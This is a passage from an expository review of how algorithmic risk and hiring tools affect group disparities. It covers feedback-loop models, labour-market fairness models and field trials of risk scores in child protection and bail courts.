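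When crime rates differ, the feedback is much stronger. If a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of patrols going to B tends to 100%. The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens, and in the basic urn it is extremely slow. B's record has to grow roughly 2,000-fold for the ratio of A's incidents to B's to fall by half. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records. In a simulation of two areas of Oakland, California, with 1% of the balls disappearing each round, the urn came to send all patrols to the busier area over 1,000 simulated days, although estimates of drug use implied that it should get 56.7%.

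Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can call from an area with no officer in it. These reports move patrols part of the way back towards the true crime rates. They remove most of the error only if they dominate the data or if the areas have similar amounts of crime, and when the areas are similar the software has little to contribute.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding some of the crimes officers discover. The more often the software sends officers to an area, the larger the share of discoveries there it should discard. In the 60/40 example, if each visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime, the officer finds about 60 crimes in A and 40 in B over 1,000 days. The software discards 60% of the discoveries in A and 40% of those in B, which leaves 24 from each. The two areas now add new records in equal numbers, and the split drifts towards 50/50.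 In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, the same filter made the predictions fluctuate noisily around the correct share, without any change to the software itself.

The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers in one area make arrests for conduct that officers in the other overlook, the filtered record will still be wrong.

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much such differences in enforcement affect risk scores. The study calculated four scores in current use for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same sex and of similar age and arrest history, black people scored higher than white people by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points of the scale, depending on the score.

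But people with the same arrest record may have committed different numbers of offences. Zilka and colleagues used national surveys to estimate how often an offence leads to an arrest in each group. Ten arrests imply 100 offences if police make an arrest in 10% of cases, and 200 if they make one in 5%. The researchers distributed the offences that had not led to an arrest at random among the people in the sample, giving more to those with more arrests for the same kind of crime. They then matched people on all their offences, real and simulated. The gap between black and white people grew to between 4.5 and 11 points, because the scores depend on arrest records, and these tended to differ between black and white people who had broken the law equally often.

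The result for black and white people held up when the researchers varied their assumptions. They found no comparable increase for Hispanic people, but those estimates were unstable, partly because the survey of crime victims included too few Hispanic people. The study is also weaker because it applies national arrest rates to one Texas county. It measures bias at a single moment and doesn't simulate what happens when police or courts act on the scores and generate new arrests.

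Computer scientists use the term *performative prediction* when acting on a prediction changes the data that the predictor later receives. The usual remedy for changing data is to retrain the model, and retraining may eventually produce the same model each time. Such a model is *stable*, but it can still be wrong about the world. In the urn with equal crime, a 60/40 split is stable because it generates records that are also split 60/40 on average. An auditor who compared the predictions with the new records would find that they agreed. A tool may also satisfy a fairness metric on the data its developers used but fail it on the data that its own use produces.

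### Standards and the incentive to train

Borrowers and residents are passive in the models so far. Job applicants can decide whether to acquire a skill, based partly on how they expect employers to treat them. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, analysed what happens when employers must give one group preferential treatment.

In their model, an employer sees only an applicant's group and a noisy signal of whether the applicant has trained, such as a test result. If the employer believes that few members of a group have trained, it demands a better result from them. Training is then less likely to get them the job, so fewer of them train, and the belief turns out to be correct. This can happen even when the two groups are identical at the start.

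A worker's incentive to train depends on how much training raises the chance of being hired. That increase is small when the hiring standard is very high or very low. If a skilled job pays $10,000 more than the alternative, the figures might be as follows.

| Hiring standard | Trained applicants who pass | Untrained applicants who pass | Expected gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 10% | 1% | $900 |
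| Moderate | 70% | 20% | $5,000 |
| Very lenient | 98% | 90% | $800 |

Suppose the law requires employers to hire the same share of each group, and they comply by lowering the standard for the group they distrust. If the standard moves from very strict to moderate, training becomes worth much more. More people train, employers revise their beliefs, and the preference eventually becomes unnecessary. But employers who think hardly anyone in the group has trained may have to use a very lenient standard to fill their places, which makes training worth even less than before. They continue to see the group as less skilled, and they are right. Coate and Loury showed that this can happen even to groups that started out equal. Economists call this outcome a *patronising equilibrium*. The disparity in skills remains even though hiring is equal, so the preference has to continue indefinitely.

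The theory does not determine whether the good or the patronising outcome will occur. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot) reports an attempt to produce both in a laboratory. The good outcome was easy to produce, but participants invested more than the theory predicted, which led them away from the patronising one. This is mildly encouraging, although years of training are a more serious commitment than a choice in an experiment.

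*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) reached a more optimistic result with different assumptions. Its model also starts with two equally able groups. A group has a poor reputation if few of its members have recently done well in skilled jobs. Training costs more for members of such a group because the group has fewer resources to draw on. Workers pass through an entry-level market and then a permanent one.

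If employers set the same training requirement for everybody, regardless of group, members of the poorer group need more ability to meet it, since each step costs them more. Fewer of them are hired, so the group's reputation stays low and its training stays expensive. The gap can last indefinitely even though every employer treats equally trained applicants equally.

Hu and Chen's remedy applies only to the entry-level market, where employers must hire from each group in proportion to its share of the population. The workers hired from the two groups then have the same range of ability. As more members of the poorer group succeed, its reputation improves and training becomes cheaper for the next generation. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge on the same outcome, after which the rule has no further effect because employers would hire proportionally anyway. If employers still want more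 skilled workers than they can find, nobody ends up worse off than under group-blind hiring, and some end up better off.

The two models differ partly in what employers can observe. In Hu and Chen's model, employers see how much each applicant has invested in training, so an applicant who invests nothing cannot get a skilled job by luck. In Coate and Loury's model, employers see only a noisy signal, so a lenient standard lets untrained people through. A hiring tool that measured skill accurately would bring a real labour market closer to Hu and Chen's model, while one that inferred skill from group averages would play the same role as the employer's stereotype.

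Hu and Chen's result also depends on the assumption that a group's success makes training cheaper for its younger members. If the extra earnings did not reach the next generation, the rule would not start this process. The proof does not establish how long convergence takes, and Hu and Chen concede that outcomes before then may not satisfy any definition of fairness.

### When only some employers comply

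Unlike a law that binds every employer, a voluntary fairness measure binds only those that adopt it. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) simulates a labour market in which the benefit of such a measure is far from proportional to the share of employers that adopt it. If 80% of employers adopt it, for example, the benefit can be far from 80% of what full adoption would bring.

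The model has 50 employers, each of which hires ten people per round, and 1,250 new applicants arrive every round. Every applicant has a score, and the disadvantaged group's scores are lower on average. Employers that do not comply hire the highest scorers. If no employer complies, the disadvantaged group's hiring rate is about 0.75 of the other group's, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Complying employers follow one of two rules. Under the first, their hires must match the general population, so a group that makes up 25% of the population gets 25% of the jobs. Under the second, their hires must match the employer's own applicant pool.

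When applicants choose employers at random, the benefit is exactly proportional to the number of employers that comply. Problems arise when applicants respond to where members of their own group get hired. In the most responsive version of the model, members of each group move towards whichever type of employer accepted more of them in the previous round.

| Rule for complying employers | Disadvantaged group's share of population | Effect on the overall hiring gap |
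|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 25% | The first 80% of employers to comply close about half of it |
| Match the population | 50% | The first 80% close none of it |
| Match own applicants | 25% | The first 20% close none of it; about 30% close all of it |
| Match own applicants | 50% | Almost the whole effect comes between 40% and 50% |

The first rule achieves less than hoped because disadvantaged applicants shift toward the complying firms, which can give them only a fixed share of the jobs. The other firms then receive fewer applications from the group and hire fewer of its members than before anyone complied, which offsets much of the gain at the complying firms. An employer that refuses to comply can therefore do more damage than its size suggests.

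The second rule has no such ceiling. If nearly all the applicants to a complying firm come from the disadvantaged group, nearly all its new workers can too. This is how 30% of employers close the whole gap. But then nobody from the group applies to the firms that do not comply, so those firms employ nobody from it, and workplaces are segregated even though hiring rates are equal.

An auditor who visited one firm at a time could miss all of this. A firm that received no applications from a group has rejected no one from that group. Under the first rule, complying and non-complying firms can show similar hiring rates for each group, because disadvantaged applicants have spread out across firms until their chances are the same at each one. Dai and colleagues conclude that an auditor may be unable to judge one employer without looking at its competitors. Audits under New York City's rule examine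 hiring software in isolation, so they would not reveal the pattern.

Dai and colleagues say that the model is not a realistic picture of the labour market. Its strongest results depend on applicants knowing how their group fared at each type of employer and being free to apply elsewhere. Many applicants know much less, and location or a lack of savings limits where they can work. Employers in the simulation also choose at random whether to comply, whereas in practice the firms with the least to change may volunteer first. Take-up may also differ among the people affected by a tool, as researchers have found in online markets.

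### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Even if every organisation complies, their combined decisions can be unfair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies this problem using *individual fairness*, the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should have similar chances.

Suppose an employer and a seller of household goods compete for the only advertising space on a web page, and the seller outbids the employer whenever both want to reach the same person. Two women are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each of them 80% of the time, which is fair. One has just had a baby, so the seller bids for her 70% of the time and for the other woman only 10% of the time. This is also fair, given what the seller is offering. But the new mother sees the job advertisement 24% of the time (80% of the remaining 30%), and the other woman sees it 72%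 of the time. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any method the website uses to settle ties, and any two tasks in which people differ, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce an unfair outcome when they compete.

The employer might notice that too few women see its advertisement and raise its bids for women in general. It would then reach more women without children, whom the seller has little interest in reaching, but still fail to reach mothers. The numbers for men and women could be equal while mothers remained excluded. The employer could not easily detect this, because it may have no data on who is a parent, and the law may forbid it to collect any.

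Dwork and Ilvento fix this by having the website choose one advertiser at random, before any bidding, and offer the space only to that advertiser. If each is chosen half the time, both women see the job advertisement 40% of the time. However, the space sometimes stays empty even though the other advertiser would have taken it, so fewer advertisements appear overall.

Several decisions about the same thing can also produce unequal results together, even when each one accepts two groups at the same rate. Suppose two colleges each admit 75% of applicants from group A and 75% from group B. In group B everyone has a 75% chance at each college. In group A half the applicants are certain to get in and the other half have a 50% chance. If everyone applies to both colleges, 93.75% of group B get at least one offer, but only 87.5% of group A do, because a second application doesn't help people who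 were certain to get into the first college.

Institutions that each select groups at unequal rates can also produce equal outcomes overall. If one college admits 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and a second college does the reverse, both fail a test of equal selection rates. Yet if everyone applies to both and the decisions are independent, 76% of each group get at least one offer. An auditor therefore has to decide which outcome matters before measuring anything. In college admissions, that may be an offer from any college, or an offer with enough financial aid for the student to accept it.

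### Real data and assumed responses

Recent work has extended these models over longer periods and run more of them on real datasets. *FairSense* (She, Kästner and Kang, 2025) presents a general simulator that generates many possible histories of a system and identifies the design choices and outside conditions that most affect its long-term fairness. The paper applies it to lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) models a decision-maker whose choices change the population over time. Fairness could be very costly in the short term, even when the two groups were nearly identical, but simple policies of investing in people could eliminate the disparity at a low cost in the long term. The paper checks these results on synthetic and real data.

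Not all of the newer results support Liu and colleagues' warning. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) concluded that requiring decisions to benefit the groups equally in the short term need not conflict with long-term fairness. Since a fairness rule can help in one model and do harm in another, its effect at a real bank depends on facts about the borrowers that cannot be derived from a theorem.

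Running a model on real data does not fully solve this problem. A file of past loan applications shows who applied and which borrowers repaid. It cannot show how people would have responded to a policy the bank never adopted, so the modeller has to assume their response, as Liu and colleagues did with their 75 and 150 points. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses real datasets with information on race and gender, and deliberately violates some of its own assumptions to test its method. This is a useful check, but it does not involve observing how people respond to a decision. A stronger test would be to forecast the change in disparity before an institution adopts a tool and compare the forecast with what happens, but published tests of this kind are hard to find.

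The models prove that certain effects are possible and show their direction under stated conditions, but they do not estimate how often those conditions occur. Nobody can infer from the urn model how many police departments have a runaway feedback loop, or from Dai and colleagues' model how much a voluntary hiring code will achieve. The models are more useful for deciding what an institution should measure. A lender that plans to equalise approval rates should find out how often the additional borrowers repay and how a default affects them. A police department should know what share of its records come from its own patrols, and an employer should track who applies as well as who gets hired.

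## Randomised experiments with people who use algorithmic advice

Researchers can use a randomised experiment to observe how people respond to a tool and compare that response with a baseline, rather than assuming the response as they must in a mathematical model.

### Laboratory and vignette experiments

Advice can widen a gap if people follow it more readily for one group than for another. Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen found this pattern in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). More than 500 online workers estimated how likely real defendants were to be rearrested or miss court, and some of them saw a risk score. When the score was higher than people would otherwise have guessed, participants raised their estimates towards it about a quarter more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants who saw the score also predicted less accurately than the score alone.

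Judges can respond unequally too. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave 340 judges a written case in which the defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent. Some judges also received a risk assessment, which made them about 15 percentage points less likely to jail the affluent defendant and about 15 points more likely to jail the poor one. One possible reason is the shift that Selbst and colleagues predicted, in which judges given a risk score focus on dangerousness over other aims of sentencing. A judge who would otherwise have treated poverty as reducing blame may then see it as a sign of risk.

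In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues tested how biased advice affects hiring choices. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The biased tool therefore created a disparity, and participants mostly did not correct it.

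Hypothetical cases allow comparisons that real court cases don't. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of a risk score, included pairs of defendants who were identical except for their race and name. But nobody goes to jail or loses a job because of the answers. Participants also work without lawyers, colleagues or a queue of other cases, any of which could change how much attention they pay to a score.

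### A child-protection score in Colorado

Field trials measure decisions that have consequences. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes one in a large Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30% of reports. Most of the families they don't investigate receive no contact, and many never learn that somebody reported them.

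The tool, which resembles an earlier one from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives each child a score from 1 to 20 that predicts how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. The chance is below 0.5% for a child who scores 1, and 48% for a child who scores 20. The model relies mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and leaves out race and ethnicity. Workers did not have to consult the score, but their notes record it in 73% of the cases where it was available.

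The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020, and the analysis covers 4,681 children. The trial randomly determined whether the team could see a household's scores, and children kept the same status if they were reported again. Grimon and Mills could therefore compare children whose scores workers could see throughout the trial with children whose scores stayed hidden.

The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which neither the tool's developers nor the social workers controlled. Among 3,431 children reported in the first year, those in the control group averaged 0.21 hospital visits for injuries. Access to the score reduced this by 0.06 visits, or 29%. The standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 6% to 51%, so the existence of a reduction is more certain than its size. A broader index of harm also fell, and the share of children in its most extreme 1% fell by about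 two-thirds. Visits for COVID did not fall, which suggests that families had not just begun to avoid hospitals.

Without the score, measured harm was higher among black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls than among other children. Access to the score reduced these four gaps by an estimated 53% to 84%. None of the reductions is statistically significant on its own, but a joint test rejects the hypothesis that no gap changed.

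The other disparity was in investigations, which can be intrusive and traumatic for a family. Without the score, workers were much more likely to investigate black children than other children, even at the same level of predicted risk. The table gives Grimon and Mills's regression estimates of this gap.

| Children | Gap without the score | Gap with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score below the median | 43 points | 2 points |
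| Score above the median | 11 points | 11 points |
| All children | 20 points | 7 points |

Workers who had the score investigated low-scoring black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. The gap in investigation rates between black children and others did not change among high-scoring children. The overall gap fell from 20 points to 7, but this change is not statistically significant.

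These results deserve more caution than the finding on injuries, because the trial included only 170 black children. The fall among low scorers is significant in the main analysis and several variants, but not when the researchers add race information from hospital records. It is also not significant in the analysis they registered before the trial, which used the full 1-to-20 score instead of dividing children at the median. Measured harm among low-scoring black children was similar with and without the tool, but the sample is too small to rule out an increase.

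### Why workers did not simply follow the score

The share of children that workers investigated hardly changed at any level of the score, and neither did the total. More investigations of children with high scores therefore do not explain why there were fewer injuries.

Workers had good reasons to depart from the score. It summarised a family's history but did not reflect the new allegation. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and scores 1. It also bars an investigation if the allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child scores 20. Before the trial, workers practised on examples that taught them not to decide by the score alone.

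Seeing the score changed which children teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited in the control group, and on about 11% when the team had seen the score. Children whom the team decided not to investigate suffered less harm later if the team had seen the score, although this result is only marginally significant. Both results suggest that workers who saw the score were better at telling which children were in danger.

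In their notes, teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody and to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the tool helped by sparing workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the caller had reported. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. This explanation of the benefits is plausible, but word counts are indirect evidence of what people were thinking.

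A simple model shows why better information might reduce a racial gap. Suppose a worker estimates a child's risk by combining an impression of the case, m, with the average risk that the worker expects for the child's group, α:

estimated risk = (1 − γ)α + γm.

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the worker's impression. Suppose the worker's impression is that a child's risk is 30 out of 100, but the worker wrongly believes that children in this group average 60. If γ is 0.5, the estimate is 45. If the tool makes the worker's impressions more reliable and γ rises to 0.8, the estimate falls to 36. The worker's belief about the group is as wrong as before, but it has less influence. Because the gap among low scorers in Colorado fell so far, Grimon and Mills suspect that there was a second effect. A low score may have led workers to compare a black child with other low-scoring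 children instead of with other black children.

### What the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, because state law would not have allowed one. Grimon and Mills instead asked which children in the control group would have been investigated if an algorithm had selected the 30% with the highest scores.

Estimating the disparities in investigation that the algorithm alone would have produced requires few assumptions, because the scores determine which children it would select. It would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the social workers did without it. Without the algorithm, the workers showed no significant gap for either group. Workers using the score came closer to treating children equally by race, ethnicity, gender and income than the algorithm alone would have, although some of these differences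 are imprecisely estimated.

Comparing harm is harder, because nobody knows what would have happened to a child if the agency had made a different choice. Grimon and Mills favoured the algorithm by assuming that children whom workers had investigated, but whom the algorithm would not have selected, would have been no worse off without the visit. For children whom the algorithm would have selected but workers had not investigated, they tried a wide range of possible benefits from an investigation. At realistic values, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone would have done under these assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

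Another option was to require an investigation of every child who scored 20. This rule might have helped in the control group, where children who had that score but were not investigated went on to suffer much more harm than average. When workers could see the score, most of that excess harm disappeared without the rule. Adding the rule would have increased the total number of investigations by 20% for a fairly small further benefit.

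### Northampton County

In a second child-protection trial, decisions did follow the score, at least for the highest scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

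Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in either decisions or outcomes. This is reassuring about the most common fear, but it is a weaker result than Colorado's, where the estimated gaps shrank. A trial can also miss a wider gap if it includes too few children from a minority group. Any test of fairness needs to examine removals and maltreatment reports separately. Removing a child from home may prevent serious abuse, but it is among the most drastic things a state can do to a family, so a fall in maltreatment reports doesn't show whether each group bore a fair share of the removals.

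### One bail score in two court systems

Courts in dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. It scores two risks from 1 to 6, that the person will miss court and that they will be arrested again, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. It uses criminal history and age but not race or gender, according to the *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* from the Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation. The lab has tested the PSA in several places. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, also funded part of the research.

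The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court received the PSA at the first hearing only if the case number ended in an even digit. The court mainly chose between a *signature bond*, which lets people go on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The shares of people who received a signature bond, calculated from the paper's counts, were as follows.

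| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| **Gender gap** | **5.5 points** | **12.0 points** |
| White people | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white people | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| **Racial gap** | **3.9 points** | **1.3 points** |

The gender gap more than doubled and the racial gap shrank, but neither change is reliable, because chance alone could easily move either gap by 8 or 9 points in samples of this size. Imai and colleagues did a more detailed analysis that also considered how each person was likely to behave after release, and described the evidence on gender as suggestive. The PSA seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men at high risk, but it had little effect on racial differences.

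The final results confirmed the finding on race. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported no statistically significant change in any measure of racial fairness. Its summary gives no separate result for gender, so the evidence that the gender gap may have widened still comes only from the first year of data.

The court took some account of the PSA. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, the share who received a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%, and bail of $500 or less became more common. But the PSA did not change how often people missed court or how many days they spent in jail. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it.

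Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If a score alters the decision in 6 cases out of 100, and the decision changes the behaviour of 5 people out of 100, the outcome should differ in about 3 cases per 1,000, so even an excellent score could achieve little.

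A comparison with Utah shows how much a tool's effect can depend on its users. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 people in the analysis. Judges there made the first decision about bail from documents alone, without a hearing or arguments from a lawyer. The Dane County figures below come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which uses an updated version of the first-year data.

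| Share of cases | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends release without cash bail | 64% | 66% |
| Judge grants it without seeing the PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Judge grants it after seeing the PSA | 74% | 24% |

The PSA recommended release at almost the same rate in both places. Its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and far more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah. Showing the PSA to the judge in Dane County made almost no difference to the overall release rate, though it brought individual decisions slightly closer to the recommendations. In Utah, showing it to judges reduced the use of cash bail. The change came almost entirely from people for whom the PSA recommended release. Judges released 20% of them without seeing the PSA and 28% when they saw it. For everybody else, the rate was about 15% either way.

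The local rules for turning scores into recommendations may differ, so this is an imperfect comparison of one tool in two settings. But given these results, it would be misleading to call the PSA harsh or lenient in itself.

The Utah results do not yet show whether the tool made the courts fairer between groups, because the main analysis adjusts for race and gender but compares average decisions across everyone. Of the people in the analysis, 42% were non-white men, 13% non-white women, 33% white men and 12% white women. The extra leniency could have narrowed a racial gap if it went mainly to non-white defendants, or widened it if judges accepted the recommendation more readily for white defendants. Green and Chen's experiment is a reason to check whether either happened.

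Both trials also raise a question about relying on human oversight. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the PSA automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who did not need it. Seeing the PSA did not make the judge more accurate either. In Utah, by contrast, the judges were harsher than the tool and still imposed cash bail on 72% of the people it recommended for release.

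Whether greater leniency in Utah was an improvement depends partly on how a community weighs unnecessary bail against further crime. The PSA cannot settle this because it predicts what people will do if released, not whether cash bail would change their behaviour. Imai and colleagues propose considering both. Two people may be equally likely to commit a crime after release, but bail would stop only the first. A court that treats them identically because they have the same risk score may burden the second person for no benefit.

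### AI assessment and who applies for a job

Job seekers can decide whether to apply, whereas the people in the child-protection and bail trials were already in the system when the researchers assigned the advice. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, one with applicants and one with the people who evaluate them.

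When applicants learned that AI would assess them, the gap between women's and men's application completion rates narrowed. Survey answers suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. In the second experiment, evaluators without AI scores rated women lower than men, and showing evaluators the scores closed that gap. Together, the two effects more than doubled women's share of the top applicants in some cases.

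An audit of selection rates among applicants would miss the first effect and could mislead. Suppose 100 women start an application, 40 finish it and the employer shortlists 10. With AI assessment, 60 finish and the employer shortlists 12. The selection rate among women who finish falls from 25% to 20%, although more women reach the shortlist.

The result depends on what applicants believe about AI, so it may not last. Publicity about a biased hiring tool could discourage women just as the prospect of a biased human evaluator did. The result may also not apply outside the technology industry, which is dominated by men, because women applying for other work may have less reason to expect bias from people. Wilson and colleagues found that evaluators also follow biased recommendations, so the benefit on the employer's side requires a reasonably fair score.

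### Why the results differ

A tool has more room to reduce a disparity where the old process treated similar people very differently. In Colorado, workers without the score investigated low-scoring black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the score gave workers who saw it a reason to reconsider. In Dane County, the racial gap in signature bonds was only about 4 points in the first year, so even closing it completely would have been hard to detect. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants had no gap to correct, so a biased tool could only introduce one.

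Discretion had different effects because the people using it had different information. The Colorado teams could use the caller's allegation, which the score left out, and they had to agree on a decision. They also knew what the score contained because local staff had helped design the tool. Utah's judges had a police officer's sworn statement and any criminal history they chose to search for, but they heard nothing from the defendant. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment had only short written profiles. People who override a score may correct it if they have relevant information to add, but otherwise they may be substituting a stereotype.

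Decision-makers also received and used the scores in different ways. Colorado's tool gave workers a number but no recommendation. The PSA came with a bail recommendation that a judge could accept or reject. Northampton's supervisors used their score mainly to identify the few cases that needed the most attention. No trial has varied only the form of the advice, so it is unclear how much of the difference this explains.

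Finally, a better decision helps only if it changes what happens next. Child-protection workers may prevent an injury by visiting the right family, but more accurate bail decisions achieve little if most defendants would behave the same way with or without bail. This could explain why injuries fell in Colorado even though the number of investigations stayed the same, while a modest change in bail decisions had no visible effect on crime in Dane County.

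### What trials miss

Randomisation gives a reliable comparison only if the tool does not affect the control group. In all the field trials of risk scores, the same staff or judges could handle cases with and without the tool. A social worker who learns from the score to pay more attention to siblings may do so for every family. Both groups would then improve, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. Similarly, a judge who becomes harsher after seeing many high scores might be harsher towards everybody, and the trial would underestimate the harm.

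Grimon and Mills looked for such *spillovers*. If workers were learning from the tool, its measured benefit should have shrunk during the trial, but it did not. If workers were neglecting children without scores, those children should have done worse on days when more of the other families had scores. The researchers found no sign of this, but this second test was too imprecise to rule out a spillover as large as the tool's main effect on harm.

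How judges respond to the tool can also affect the size of the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate a trial with several judges who react to the tool in different ways. The estimated effect on decisions differed from the one in the original trial. Grimon and Mills describe the early Dane County analysis as an evaluation of a single judge, so more cases from the same courtroom would make the estimate more precise but would not show how another judge might use the score.

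Trials also need many more people to detect a change in disparity than to detect a change in the average. The average can be estimated from everybody in both groups, but measuring the disparity requires four separate rates, and the smallest group limits how accurate the result can be. The Dane County analysis included only 154 non-white women, of whom 73 had cases with the PSA. Researchers could recruit more sites or pool results from several counties, as the Access to Justice Lab intends to do with its PSA trials.

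Some people never enter the comparison. The Colorado trial could include only families who had been the subject of a call, so any bias in whom teachers, doctors and neighbours report remained in both trial groups. The tool could not score 9% of calls because they came in outside normal hours or were too urgent to wait. Utah's software excluded people whose criminal records from other states it could not read. If such exclusions affect one group more than another, the change in disparity within the trial may differ from the change across the whole institution.

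The slowest effects are the hardest for a trial to capture. The Colorado model was trained on records from 2010 to 2014, so the decisions it influenced during the trial could not yet affect its training. A 17-month trial also could not show whether workers who rely on a score for ten years lose the ability to judge a case without one, or whether the agency starts to recruit less experienced staff. Managers also have less reason to reorganise the office around the score while half the cases still have none. When the trial ended on 30 March 2022, the county made the tool available for every incoming call, including calls about children in the control group, which ended the randomised comparison.

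## Before-and-after studies in courts and child protection

Most institutions that adopt a risk tool introduce it everywhere at once, so researchers have no randomised control group and must compare decisions before and after the change. In a *difference-in-differences* study, they take the change in a group affected by a reform, subtract the change over the same period in an unaffected group, and attribute the difference to the reform. The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform.

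When the outcome is a disparity, the calculation has an extra step. Suppose a sentencing tool applies only to nonviolent crimes. Over the same years, the racial gap in jailing rises by 3 points for nonviolent crimes and by 2 points for all other crimes. The tool's estimated effect on the gap is the difference, 1 point. Economists call this method *triple differences*.

### Kentucky's bail reform

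Supporters of risk tools in criminal justice often hoped to reduce incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Kentucky and Virginia as case studies and warned that the effects depend crucially on how judges use the tools. Kentucky's pretrial reform gave judges a risk rating to consider when they set bail, but they could override it.

The racial gap in incarceration grew after the reform. A 2019 study by the economist Alex Albright, summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, found two reasons. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the tool more often than judges elsewhere. Judges also overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was black. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) attributes the growth in pretrial disparities largely to regional differences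 in the use of risk tools.

Regional differences in how judges respond to a tool can create a racial gap even if no judge treats black and white defendants differently. Imagine a state with two counties that both release 50% of white defendants and 50% of black defendants without cash bail. County A has 800 white defendants and 200 black ones, and county B has 200 white defendants and 800 black ones. Judges in A respond to a new tool by releasing 70% of each group, while judges in B ignore it. Across the state, the release rate rises to 66% for white defendants and 54% for black defendants, a gap of 12 points.

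An auditor at either courthouse would find no disparity there. Nobody is worse off than before, and the state could close the gap by persuading the judges in B to use the tool, without changing the software. Unequal overrides are more troubling because people with the same rating receive different treatment. They don't prove bias on their own, since a judge may know something about a case that the rating leaves out.

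A rating and a recommendation can also have separate effects. Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, probably because a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. But some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

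### Virginia's sentencing tool

In the 1990s Virginia lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud if they had no violent convictions and the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The score gave points for criminal history, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added nine. If the total was below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation.

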